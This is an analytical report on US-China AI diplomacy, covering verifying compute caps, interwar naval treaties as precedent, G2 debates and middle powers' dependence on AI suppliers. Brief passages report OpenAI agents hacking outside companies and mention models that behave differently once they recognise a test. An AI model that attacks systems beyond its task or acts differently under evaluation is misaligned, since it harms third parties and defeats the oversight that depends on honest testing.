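Each leader's position makes the other's easier to defend. Trump can say that China would not slow down, and Xi can say that Washington rejects international rules and restricts China's access to chips. Neither has had to find out whether the other would accept a limit that applied equally to both countries.

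### Promises, statements and plans

The results since 2024 differ a good deal in how firm they are and in who has confirmed them.

| Date | Outcome | Type | Who has confirmed it publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Political statement | Both governments |
| September 2026 | Regular dialogue on AI | Plan to talk | Both governments |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Plan to set up a channel | Both governments |
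| September 2026 | Memorandum on military crisis communication | Plan to sign a document | Both governments |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | Political statement | Bessent |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" | Political statement | Trump |
| November 2026 | Action plan for strategic stability | Plan to write a document | China |

The table has no row for binding commitments because the two governments have made none. Governments still often keep political promises, because breaking them would be embarrassing or would invite the other side to do the same, and a channel can work without a treaty. But the broader promises have the weakest evidence behind them. The two governments jointly confirmed a narrow statement about nuclear weapons, while the wider claims about military AI and guardrails rest on American officials' remarks in television interviews.

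Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They will probably spend much of their time on trade, because they still have to settle planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of a truce that expires in January 2027. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new agreement on AI is more likely to come from the two leaders' own meeting than from the summit. The most useful agreement would be a modest one that defines an incident in writing and names an office in each capital to take the other's calls.

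## What would a lasting AI agreement between them need?

A lasting agreement would need a rule that each country can check without relying on the other's word, and a way to revise the rule as AI and the balance of power change. Promises to share warnings or testing methods need little checking and could be made now. A limit on the scale of AI development would need inspectors in both countries' data centres. Engineers are working on tools that would make inspection less intrusive, but most of these tools are years from being reliable.

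### From warnings to limits

The table runs from the easiest agreement to the hardest.

| Agreement | What each side would gain | What it would reveal | How cheating would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Time to protect its networks, and less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | The weakness that let the system escape | Victims in the other country notice an attack nobody reported |
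| Shared testing methods | Better tests, and results it can compare with its own | Which abilities it fears, and gaps in its own tests | Another laboratory repeats a test and gets a different result |
| Action against criminals and terrorists | Fewer attacks on banks and hospitals | Intelligence sources | Attacks keep coming from groups the other government could have stopped |
| Limits on military uses | Less risk of an accidental war | Weapons software and war plans | Often only when someone uses the weapon |
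| Limits on pace or scale | Time for safety work without falling behind | Where its chips are and what they do | Inspections, chip counts and a search for hidden sites |

The planned channel for AI incidents would be a first step toward sharing warnings. At a Brookings discussion in October, covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan recommended "selective sharing", in which the two governments start with limited information, some of it already public, and add more over time. This would avoid a long negotiation over what each must disclose, but it would do little in the first hours of an emergency, when nothing is public yet.

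At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued for technical exchanges on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI and how to test a model that may behave differently once it recognises a test. Neither country would have to restrain itself in return. Joint work might also answer a Chinese complaint. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing writes that American institutions set most of the standards for judging American products, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" have come to serve industrial policy. Dong wants scientists from several countries to decide together what to test, and third parties to replicate the results. But a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains examples of such attacks, so the two governments would probably share their methods and keep the most dangerous test questions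 to themselves.

An agreement on misuse would have to bar certain users from the AI abilities it covers, because neither government will give up those abilities. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that both governments want AI that can find unknown software flaws or persuade people to become spies. He suggests joint research on digital fingerprints that would show which model an attacker had used. These fingerprints would be especially useful for open-weight models, which developers cannot withdraw after release, although a skilled attacker might remove the fingerprint.

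Military limits are harder still, because a software update can turn a drone that waits for an operator's approval into one that doesn't, without any visible change. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage, since the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. He would start with standards and guidelines. His objection is strong for weapons software but weaker for large-scale training, which depends on chips that inspectors can count.

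### The letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked outside computer systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and that OpenAI had to pause its model training. A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading American laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

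Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to the programmer Willison (2026).

The letter asks for the means to slow down, but as Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. That order is sensible because the tools take years to develop, and a government that decides it wants a limit will need them at once. It also makes the letter easy to sign, because people can agree that the tools should exist while disagreeing completely about when to use them.

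Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to share their concerns about losing control of AI and to begin discussing steps to moderate the speed of its development. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact in which agreed warning signs would trigger enforceable limits. Such a pact might be easier to sign than an immediate limit, since each government could hope that the warning signs would never appear. The signs would have to be very specific. Otherwise, just when the two governments needed to act, they would argue about whether one had appeared.

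### Checking a limit on training

Most designs for a limit on scale cap the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Inspectors can estimate this number from how many chips a developer used and for how long. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals, four of which name a cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the strictest cap, 10²⁴ operations, and a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Another proposal sets the cap at 10²⁵, and two set it at 10²⁷. Training DeepSeek's 2024 model V3 took more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the strictest cap would have prohibited it.

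Checking starts with each country declaring its data centres above an agreed size, including who owns them, which chips they hold and what those chips are being used for. A declaration proves nothing by itself, but inspectors can test it against what they find, and any unlisted data centre above that size is a violation whatever it contains.

Inspectors would then visit data centres to count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says this could begin immediately if governments granted access. To keep the count accurate, inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that leading AI chips need, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, so there are few places to watch. But Huawei increasingly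 relies on factories in mainland China, which would also have to admit inspectors.

Inspectors would next need to check that the chips are doing what their owner declared. Suppose a company declares that it uses a site only to answer users' questions. *If You Can't Trust, Then Verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sketches how a foreign inspector could test this without reading the questions. The company stores its inputs on site and gives the inspector a hash of each output, a short code that changes if anyone alters the output. The inspector picks outputs at random, a secure machine on site repeats the work, and the inspector compares the codes. If 1% of the entries were false, 500 random checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

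Random checks can expose false entries but cannot reveal work that the company never entered. To detect undeclared work, inspectors need to know how much work the site could have done. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating this from measurements such as power use and comparing the total with the declared work. A site that used far more electricity than its declared work required would need to explain the difference. The method is still imprecise, because chips can run the same program more or less efficiently, and repeating a calculation does not always give exactly the same answer.

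Finally, an agreement needs a way to find undeclared sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit into a shipping container.

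These results assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government might be able to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. Published information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a company. They expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

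Whether a hidden site matters depends on the cap. An H100 performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so reaching each cap would take the following times.

| Hidden site | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 29 days | 9 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 3 days | 9 months |

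A generous cap is therefore much easier to enforce than a strict one, but it also permits more dangerous models. This trade-off gets worse with time, because better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 in a little over two years, and satellites might miss a site that small. A cheat could also divide the work among many small sites, which Scher and Thiergart give as a reason to track chips instead of buildings.

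### What works now

Baker and colleagues divide the methods into six layers, each of which might expose a violation even if the others failed.

| Layer | What might expose a violation | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | An employee reports a secret project | Nearly ready, but depends on staff loyalty |
| Interviews | Employees contradict one another | Nearly ready, but some people lie well |
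| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages | In use, but hard to prove to others |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips does not match the declared work | Needs development and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors | Power use does not match the declared work | Needs development and testing |
| Security features in chips | The chip's own record shows forbidden work | Some exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |

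If each of the six layers had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶). If one trick defeated them all, the chance would stay near 30%. A secret project on a remote military base, with its own power supply and carefully chosen staff, might come close to defeating all six.

The chance of detection also has to be high enough to deter. Let *q* be that chance, *G* the gain from cheating successfully and *L* the loss from getting caught. Cheating pays if

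(1 − q) × G > q × L.

At 88%, the gain would have to be at least 7.5 times the loss. That is probably enough to protect most agreements, but it may not protect a limit on frontier AI if one government believes that breaking the limit would bring lasting dominance.

The tools that would help a treaty most are the least mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that meters built into chips, mathematical proof of what a training run did and hardware off-switches are still at the research stage. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes those working on the technology as a small group of engineers. One firm, Amodo, is testing network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a testbed at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded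 team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the failures as well. Amodo has a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, so Lucid's results will be more informative. Monitoring one rack is also much easier than monitoring a data centre with 100,000 chips, some of which may belong to people trying to cheat.

Even perfect knowledge of a training run would not show that the resulting model was safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that favours halting the development of superintelligence, concedes in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods that it is still difficult to judge what a frontier model can do. A cap on the number of operations avoids this problem because operations can be counted, but it prohibits some harmless models and allows some dangerous ones.

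For now, access for inspectors matters more than technology. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that China already admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The precedent is useful but limited, because China, like the United States, chooses which civilian nuclear sites to open to the agency's inspectors. AI inspectors would need to visit sites that the host country would prefer to keep closed.

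Experts from both countries are at least working on the same problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, has Chinese and Western co-authors. It distinguishes between verification through oversight, proof and infrastructure, and calls for research that both countries can trust. Developing the tools jointly would address the objection that nobody will let a rival install a device it designed itself inside an important data centre. Dong, in Beijing, similarly argues that verification should begin without waiting for trust, because it reduces the need for trust.

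### Ratios at sea, 1922 to 1936

The naval treaties between the world wars are the best example of rivals fixing the ratio of their forces while their relative power was changing. In 1916 the US Congress had approved a fleet that would rival or surpass Britain's, and Japan was also building quickly. At a conference in Washington in February 1922, the three countries agreed with France and Italy to scrap dozens of ships and stop building most new battleships for ten years. The treaty limited the total tonnage of the largest ships in a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, with about 1.7 each for France and Italy. A 1930 treaty signed in London extended the limits to smaller ships.

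| Tonnage allowed | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships and battlecruisers, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Submarines, 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Britain had been the leading naval power for more than a century, but it accepted parity with the United States because the alternative was probably second place. It owed the United States billions of dollars from the war, and the American economy was more than twice as large as its own. The United States could have outbuilt Britain, but American politicians accepted parity because they did not want to pay for the fleet they had approved. Neither country regarded the other as a likely enemy, which made the bargain much easier to reach than one between Washington and Beijing would be.

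Japan had wanted a battleship limit set at 70% of the American one. American codebreakers had read its telegrams and knew its delegates would settle for 60%. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% because Japan would have fallen further behind in an unlimited race. Japan also got a ban on new American and British fortifications across much of the western Pacific, which made its smaller fleet very strong near home.

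Many Japanese officers nevertheless saw the ratio as an official statement that Japan was inferior. After the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, overrode the naval staff to accept the London terms, a nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the following year. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, and its aims in China became much harder to reconcile with a defensive fleet. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of a new conference in January 1936 when the other powers refused it equality, and the limits lapsed at the end of that year. Japan then built the battleship *Yamato*, at nearly twice the old weight limit.

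The revision clause in the 1922 Washington treaty let a government call a conference if it thought changed circumstances affected its security, and required the United States to arrange one after eight years to consider new technology. But the clause had no formula for changing the ratio, so any increase for Japan needed the consent of the countries that would lose by it. The treaty also limited the size of each cruiser but not the total number, and the navies competed in cruisers until 1930.

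An AI agreement would need revision much sooner. If the American stock of compute doubled each year without an agreement and China's tripled, China would close the present seven-to-one gap in less than five years. An agreement that fixed the ratio at seven to one would require China to give up that equality. These growth rates are invented, but Beijing would make a similar calculation before signing. A ratio that followed each country's chip production would be fairer, though it would also reward both countries for building more chip factories.

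The same cap on each country's largest training run might work better than a ratio, because it would leave the United States its extra chips for other work without formally ranking China second. The agreement could expire after two or three years unless both countries renewed it, and a joint technical body could propose lower caps as training methods improved. Cheating might be harder to answer in time than it was under naval limits. A battleship took about three years to build, so a country that caught another cheating could respond before the ship was ready, whereas a hidden AI project might finish in days.

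### Before or after parity?

The case for bargaining from a lead is that China has little reason to accept limits if it expects to win without them. In an essay on two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies can shape the rules for AI if they keep their advantage, above all in compute. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accept that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently second, but think Washington should threaten to throttle China's AI development to obtain a mutual deal.

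A threat works only if complying removes it, so Beijing would gain little by agreeing if the United States kept its export controls whatever China did. In his November essay, Amodei argues that Washington should seek coordination with China on safety while also "holding the line on export controls". Washington could do both when negotiating over warnings and tests, which require little sacrifice from China. In exchange for a limit on scale, China would probably demand some relief from the controls, and the United States would have to decide whether a verified limit was worth more than a larger lead.

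Others think that only equals accept limits, and the Soviet Union refused a missile freeze until it had nearly caught up with the United States. Benjamin Boudreaux and others, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude from this that a rival will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The naval treaties partly support this view, because the equal ratio between Britain and the United States caused far less trouble than Japan's unequal one. But Japan still signed from a weaker position, and the limits on battleships lasted almost 15 years.

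Waiting for parity is a serious risk because the compute needed for a dangerous model is falling, and hidden sites will become harder to find as it does. By the time an agreement is politically easier, it might be impossible to check. This is a reason to start with an equal cap while dangerous training still needs very large data centres, even if both governments at first set it too high to slow anyone down. They would gain experienced inspectors and a tested procedure, and could lower the cap later.

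A promise may not bind the leading country once its lead has grown. Patell and Guest explain that reputation is a poor guarantee because American voters might not punish a president who strengthened the country by breaking a promise to a foreign rival. Other governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation.

An agreement can reduce this problem by exposing the leader's first step towards breaking it. If Washington expelled Chinese inspectors from its data centres, Beijing would not have to prove what was happening inside. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. China could then end its own restraint before the United States gained a decisive advantage, provided that advantage took months rather than days to build.

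## What would a two-power order mean for other countries?

For most countries, a two-power order would mean living with AI rules they had little part in writing and buying AI from suppliers that could cut them off. It might also make them safer, if the two powers used their position to prevent a war or a serious AI accident. Middle powers, which have economic, technical or diplomatic weight but are not superpowers, can reduce their dependence, but none can match the United States or China in frontier AI.

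### The case for a G2

In the mid-2000s, the American economist C. Fred Bergsten proposed a G2, in which the United States and China would manage the world economy together. The Wire's *Seven signs that the US and China have already divided the world* gives examples of the two countries acting together since then. They helped steady the financial system in 2008–09, and their understanding on climate change made the Paris Agreement of 2015 possible. The article's account that other countries simply ratified what the two had already settled overstates their control, since small island states successfully pressed for the 1.5°C goal in Paris. The United States has also left the agreement twice, so a deal between two powers lasts only as long as domestic politics in both countries supports it.

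Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen who advises Beijing, wants a more formal arrangement. He told a forum in July that an "institutionalised" G2 could offer a "structural guarantee" of peace (Wang 2026, *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace*). He made the case more fully in a September essay, published just before Xi's visit to Washington. In it, he compares the United States to the kings of China's Zhou dynasty, who kept their title while regional lords fought over the country. He sees order as a public good that only large states can supply and that smaller ones enjoy for free.

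Zheng thinks AI strengthens this argument. Other countries have parts of the technology, but he sees almost no chance that any of them could assemble whole systems as China and the United States do. He also doubts that people will take AI's dangers seriously before an event comparable to the atomic bombings of 1945. The figures for compute and models support his point about whole systems. They show that no rule for frontier AI can work without both countries, but they don't show that the two countries should write the rules alone.

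In *Can a G-2 order work in a multilateral world?* (The Straits Times, 2026), the retired Singaporean diplomat Kishore Mahbubani and his co-writer Li Li want the US and China to provide "coordination and leadership, not co-hegemony". In AI, leadership might mean agreeing on a test for dangerous models and inviting other countries to use it. Deciding together which countries may own large clusters of chips would be co-hegemony. The line is less clear in practice, because a standard that both powers adopt may be hard for other countries to refuse.

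### Objections, and Beijing's dislike of the name

Several European leaders fear being left out of deals that affect their countries. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, met in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Europe rejects 'Yalta 2.0' for Ukraine after Trump meets Putin and Xi* (2026) quotes the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, saying hours later that "a Yalta format will not bring peace". At Yalta in 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled much of Poland's future without Polish representatives. Merz was talking about Ukraine, but a government that held this view would be unlikely to welcome AI rules made the same way.

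French president Emmanuel Macron told students in Seoul in April that Europe's aim was not to be "the vassals of two hegemonic powers", according to RBC-Ukraine's *Macron urges world to unite against US dominance* (2026). European and American interests are also diverging. Froman (2026) observes in *Trading Places* that Europe seems to be preparing for a possible trade war with China just as Washington seeks détente. A G2 might therefore settle disputes on terms that suit Washington and leave Europe to face Beijing alone.

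India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, wants US–China relations to be neither too hot nor too good (IANS, *You don't want it to be too hot*, 2026). An intense rivalry would pressure India to choose sides, and a very close friendship could let the two countries settle Asian questions without India. He seems fairly relaxed about the second danger, saying in Prokerala's *World moving towards multipolarity* that competition between the two limits what they can agree on for everyone else. Chellaney is more worried. In *What a Sino-American G2 would mean for Asian security* (2026), he calls the US–China G2 highly unstable and thinks it could make an Asia with a single dominant power more likely.

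India also has an older reason to be suspicious. It never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as a bargain that lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and denies them to the rest. India would see a US–Chinese agreement to keep the most capable AI from other countries in much the same way, even if its purpose were safety.

Beijing also rejects the "G2" label, which Trump used for his 2025 meeting with Xi in South Korea. When a journalist asked the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, about the idea in March 2026, he said China did not agree with the logic of co-governance by major powers, according to ThePrint. In *Multipolarity is what the international landscape should look like* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang points out that the world has more than 190 countries and calls for an "equal and orderly multipolar world". "Equal" means that every country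 has a place whatever its size, and "orderly" means that all follow the UN Charter.

China has practical reasons to reject the G2 label. It presents itself as a champion of developing countries, many of which would resent two powers running world affairs. Accepting the label could also bring demands that China pay for more of the world's problems. But China could still work with the United States in this way without using the name. In Lianhe Zaobao's *中美俄“三国协调”可替代特朗普G2构想* (2026), Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing does not accept the G2 but suggests a "concert" of two powers, or of three with Russia. Zheng was more careful in September than in July, writing that China and the United States were two superpowers, not a "Group of Two" on the model of the G7.

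Chan Heng Chee, Singapore's ambassador-at-large, thinks a G2 is emerging and that the world already counts China as a member, even if Beijing is reluctant (LKYCIC, *A China-US “Group of Two” (G2) Is Emerging*, 2026). Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University disagrees, arguing in StratNews Global's *G-2 not feasible, G-0 era coming, says Chinese expert* that two competitors cannot lead together. He expects a decade with no leadership.

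The Shenzhen meeting gave other governments reason for concern. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* (2026), a journalist described a joint declaration in which the three leaders agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. None of their countries belongs to the court, but about 120 others do. Asked whether such meetings weaken institutions where everyone has a seat, Guo replied that China regards all countries as equal and seeks no sphere of influence.

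### How a supplier can cut a country off

Relying on foreign AI is different from relying on foreign oil because AI requires several things at once, and their suppliers can withdraw some faster than others.

| What a country needs | Leading suppliers | How it could lose access | What it would still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, with Huawei far behind | Washington refuses export licences | Existing chips, for several years |
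| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba and Huawei in parts of Asia | The provider closes an account | Data and software it has copied elsewhere |
| Closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The developer blocks a user or a country | Nothing, until it moves to another model |
| Open-weight models | Mostly Chinese companies | The developer stops publishing new versions | The downloaded model, which slowly becomes outdated |
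| Technical standards | Large companies and standards bodies | Foreign buyers require a test it cannot pass | Products it can sell at home |

Users have already lost access to American technology in several ways. In 2024 OpenAI blocked access to its models from China. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft email account after Washington imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. After the US Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026, customers waited 19 days to regain access to its two best models. That dispute was between Washington and an American company, so a foreign hospital or bank could have been harmed even if its own government had done nothing to provoke it.

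Technical standards affect other countries slowly, but the effects can last. If American and Chinese developers test their models in incompatible ways, a company in Brazil or Vietnam may have to build its product twice or give up one market. In Dayanand's *What the US–China race for AI dominance means for energy security*, Henrietta Levin of CSIS warns of a "balkanisation" of AI standards. She expects a partly bipolar order in which the two leaders set the pace and other countries shape how people use and regulate the technology.

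### Two ways of exporting AI

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the "full-stack" American AI package, which includes chips, cloud services, models, security and applications. Groups of companies propose the packages, and government lenders can help foreign buyers pay. Werbach notes that a White House adviser described the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware" around the world. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) In Werbach's view, the Biden administration counted allies that accepted shared commitments as part of American AI, whereas Washington now uses the term for any AI that runs on foundations the United States controls.

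This approach is less politically demanding for a buyer but leaves it more exposed to the supplier's government. The buyer gets the best technology available and one supplier to call when something breaks, but that government can change the terms. Since November 2026, for example, Malaysian cloud companies have needed an American licence for advanced chips, whoever their customers are.

China mainly exports open-weight models, which users can download and keep. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme built a new version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after using an American base for an earlier one. A Chinese model may still reflect the Communist Party's line on subjects such as Taiwan, and removing it requires further training. China is weaker in hardware, because Huawei cannot meet domestic demand and so has few chips to export.

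In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, to help countries share AI's benefits and coordinate their rules. Membership and free models may attract governments that cannot afford the American package. The proposal fits Wang Yi's talk of equality, but founding and hosting the organisation would also give China an advantage in setting its agenda. Poor countries would still lack computing power unless the organisation could supply it.

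### The Emirates between two suppliers

A middle power can join one side, buy from both, build its own capacity or pool resources with others. Most do some of each. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in February 2026, but it also belongs with China to the BRICS group of emerging economies. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, calls this approach "multi-alignment".

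Buying from both suppliers makes a country less likely to lose all its supply but more likely to lose some of it. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of cutting the country off over the next decade. If the country buys everything from one, it has a 10% chance of losing everything. If it buys half from each, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance of losing at least half rises to 19%. The calculation also assumes that dealing with one supplier does not anger the other. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to install 3,000 Huawei AI chips. Her office withdrew the statement a day later, after an American official had drawn attention to it.

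The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in using money and energy to gain a place in AI. Abdulla Al Khaja of the Emirati research centre TRENDS told Dayanand that Gulf states want to use AI to improve their international position, not simply to choose sides. But getting American chips required something close to choosing a side. The state-backed company G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

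In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Each H100-equivalent needs about one kilowatt, including cooling, so the campus could eventually run five million of them, two and a half times China's present stock. The first stage is only 200 megawatts, and progress depends on American permission. Reuters reported that a preliminary deal would allow the Emirates to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In November 2025 Washington approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of these chips for G42.

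So American companies may own most of the computing power in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates would gain income, skills and some influence, since Washington would be reluctant to abandon such an investment, but less independence than the size of the campus suggests. The country has more freedom in its choice of models. In 2025 G42 and a local university released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and run on American chips. Washington has so far tolerated this use of technology from both powers, perhaps because an open-weight model needs no continuing contact with its Chinese developer.

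Few countries could copy the Emirates. Al Khaja also warns of a second digital divide between countries that can afford computing power and those that still lack reliable connections, even if they own the minerals the industry needs.

### Can Europe build its own?

The European Union is the clearest test of whether rich countries can build AI capacity together. It has a large market and strong researchers, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the EU depends heavily on American cloud services. Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the European cloud market and European providers about 15%.

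The European Commission plans a €20 billion fund for up to five AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At $40,000 a chip, 500,000 chips would cost $20 billion. That would use up most of the fund and leave little for buildings or power, so the plan needs a good deal of private money. If each chip matched two H100s in computing power, the five sites together would have the equivalent of a million H100s, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 million for OpenAI alone. The sites could still train useful models and keep public services running in a dispute with a foreign supplier.

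Europe's leading AI developer, the French company Mistral, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, including €1.3 billion from ASML. That is a lot by European standards but little compared with the sums available to its American rivals. A good open-weight model that European companies could run on computers they control would be a more realistic aim than matching those rivals, even if the model were several months behind.

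Regulation gives Europe a different kind of power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A developer that wants European customers has to comply, wherever it trained its model. But the law covers only models that companies place on the European market, so a laboratory outside Europe could still keep a dangerous system for its own research. Companies could also release their best models in Europe later than elsewhere, or not at all.

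Middle powers would look much stronger if they pooled their resources. Together, the countries other than the United States and China have nearly twice as much AI compute as China. South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory, and American export controls work well partly because the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate. In return, these governments could in principle ask for a share in writing the rules.

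The comparison with China is somewhat misleading, since American companies own many of the chips in other countries. Zheng doubts that middle powers can act as one, because many of them rely on the United States for defence, and Europe has become more dependent on it since Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The economist Danny Quah is more hopeful. He accepts that small and middle powers cannot replace a hegemon but thinks they can build enough rules and alternatives to manage without one. In AI, they might share a reserve of computing power or recognise each other's safety tests. Jaishankar similarly argues that governments need only a reasonable degree of convergence to work together, which is much easier to achieve than a common foreign policy.

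### What the UN and the summits can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which covers military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and must summarise the evidence on AI every year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and others, and the UN scheduled its first session for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027.

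The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. China voted in favour and the United States voted against, with the US representative calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) reports that Trump later vowed in Shenzhen to block any "globalist regulation" of AI. Werbach points out that American withdrawal will increase China's influence in international organisations but may also reduce the organisations' own influence.

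The AI summits have also moved away from seeking binding rules. At Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, made safety promises. In Paris in 2025, China signed the final statement but the United States and Britain did not. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, which was non-binding and largely about spreading AI's benefits. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

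These bodies can only advise the two leading powers. No UN vote could make the United States or China stop a training run, and both have vetoes in the Security Council. Advice can still matter if someone else can act on it. If the panel found that a type of model was unsafe, the European Commission could use the finding to enforce EU law, and a bank in Jakarta might refuse to buy such a model. The Seoul promises also encouraged companies to publish safety policies, which journalists and courts can now compare with what the companies do.

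Climate policy shows the limits of what a scientific panel can achieve. Over decades, a UN panel has persuaded almost every government that warming is real, yet the climate conference that ended on 22 November 2026 produced no overarching political deal. An AI panel would start with weaker evidence and a technology that changes much faster. It could do the most good by giving governments outside the two leading countries an assessment that did not come from Washington, Beijing or a company with a commercial interest. Kahler (2026), in *Global Governance in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks that alternatives to the major powers must play a larger role whether the aim is to preserve, reform or replace the present order.

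### Companies and Russia

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that large technology companies had become powers in their own right, because they control digital spaces that governments barely understand. AI has strengthened his argument, since companies such as OpenAI now negotiate directly with foreign governments about data centres. When the government in Abu Dhabi or Paris wants access to frontier AI, the company's decision matters as well as the US government's.

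Companies remain subject to the states where they operate. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department in June, and a Chinese developer has even less room to refuse its government. Companies have no armies and cannot sign treaties. They are better understood as a limit on what the two governments can promise. For example, Washington cannot guarantee an early warning about a runaway AI system if the developer hides the accident. An agreement would therefore need domestic laws that bind companies.

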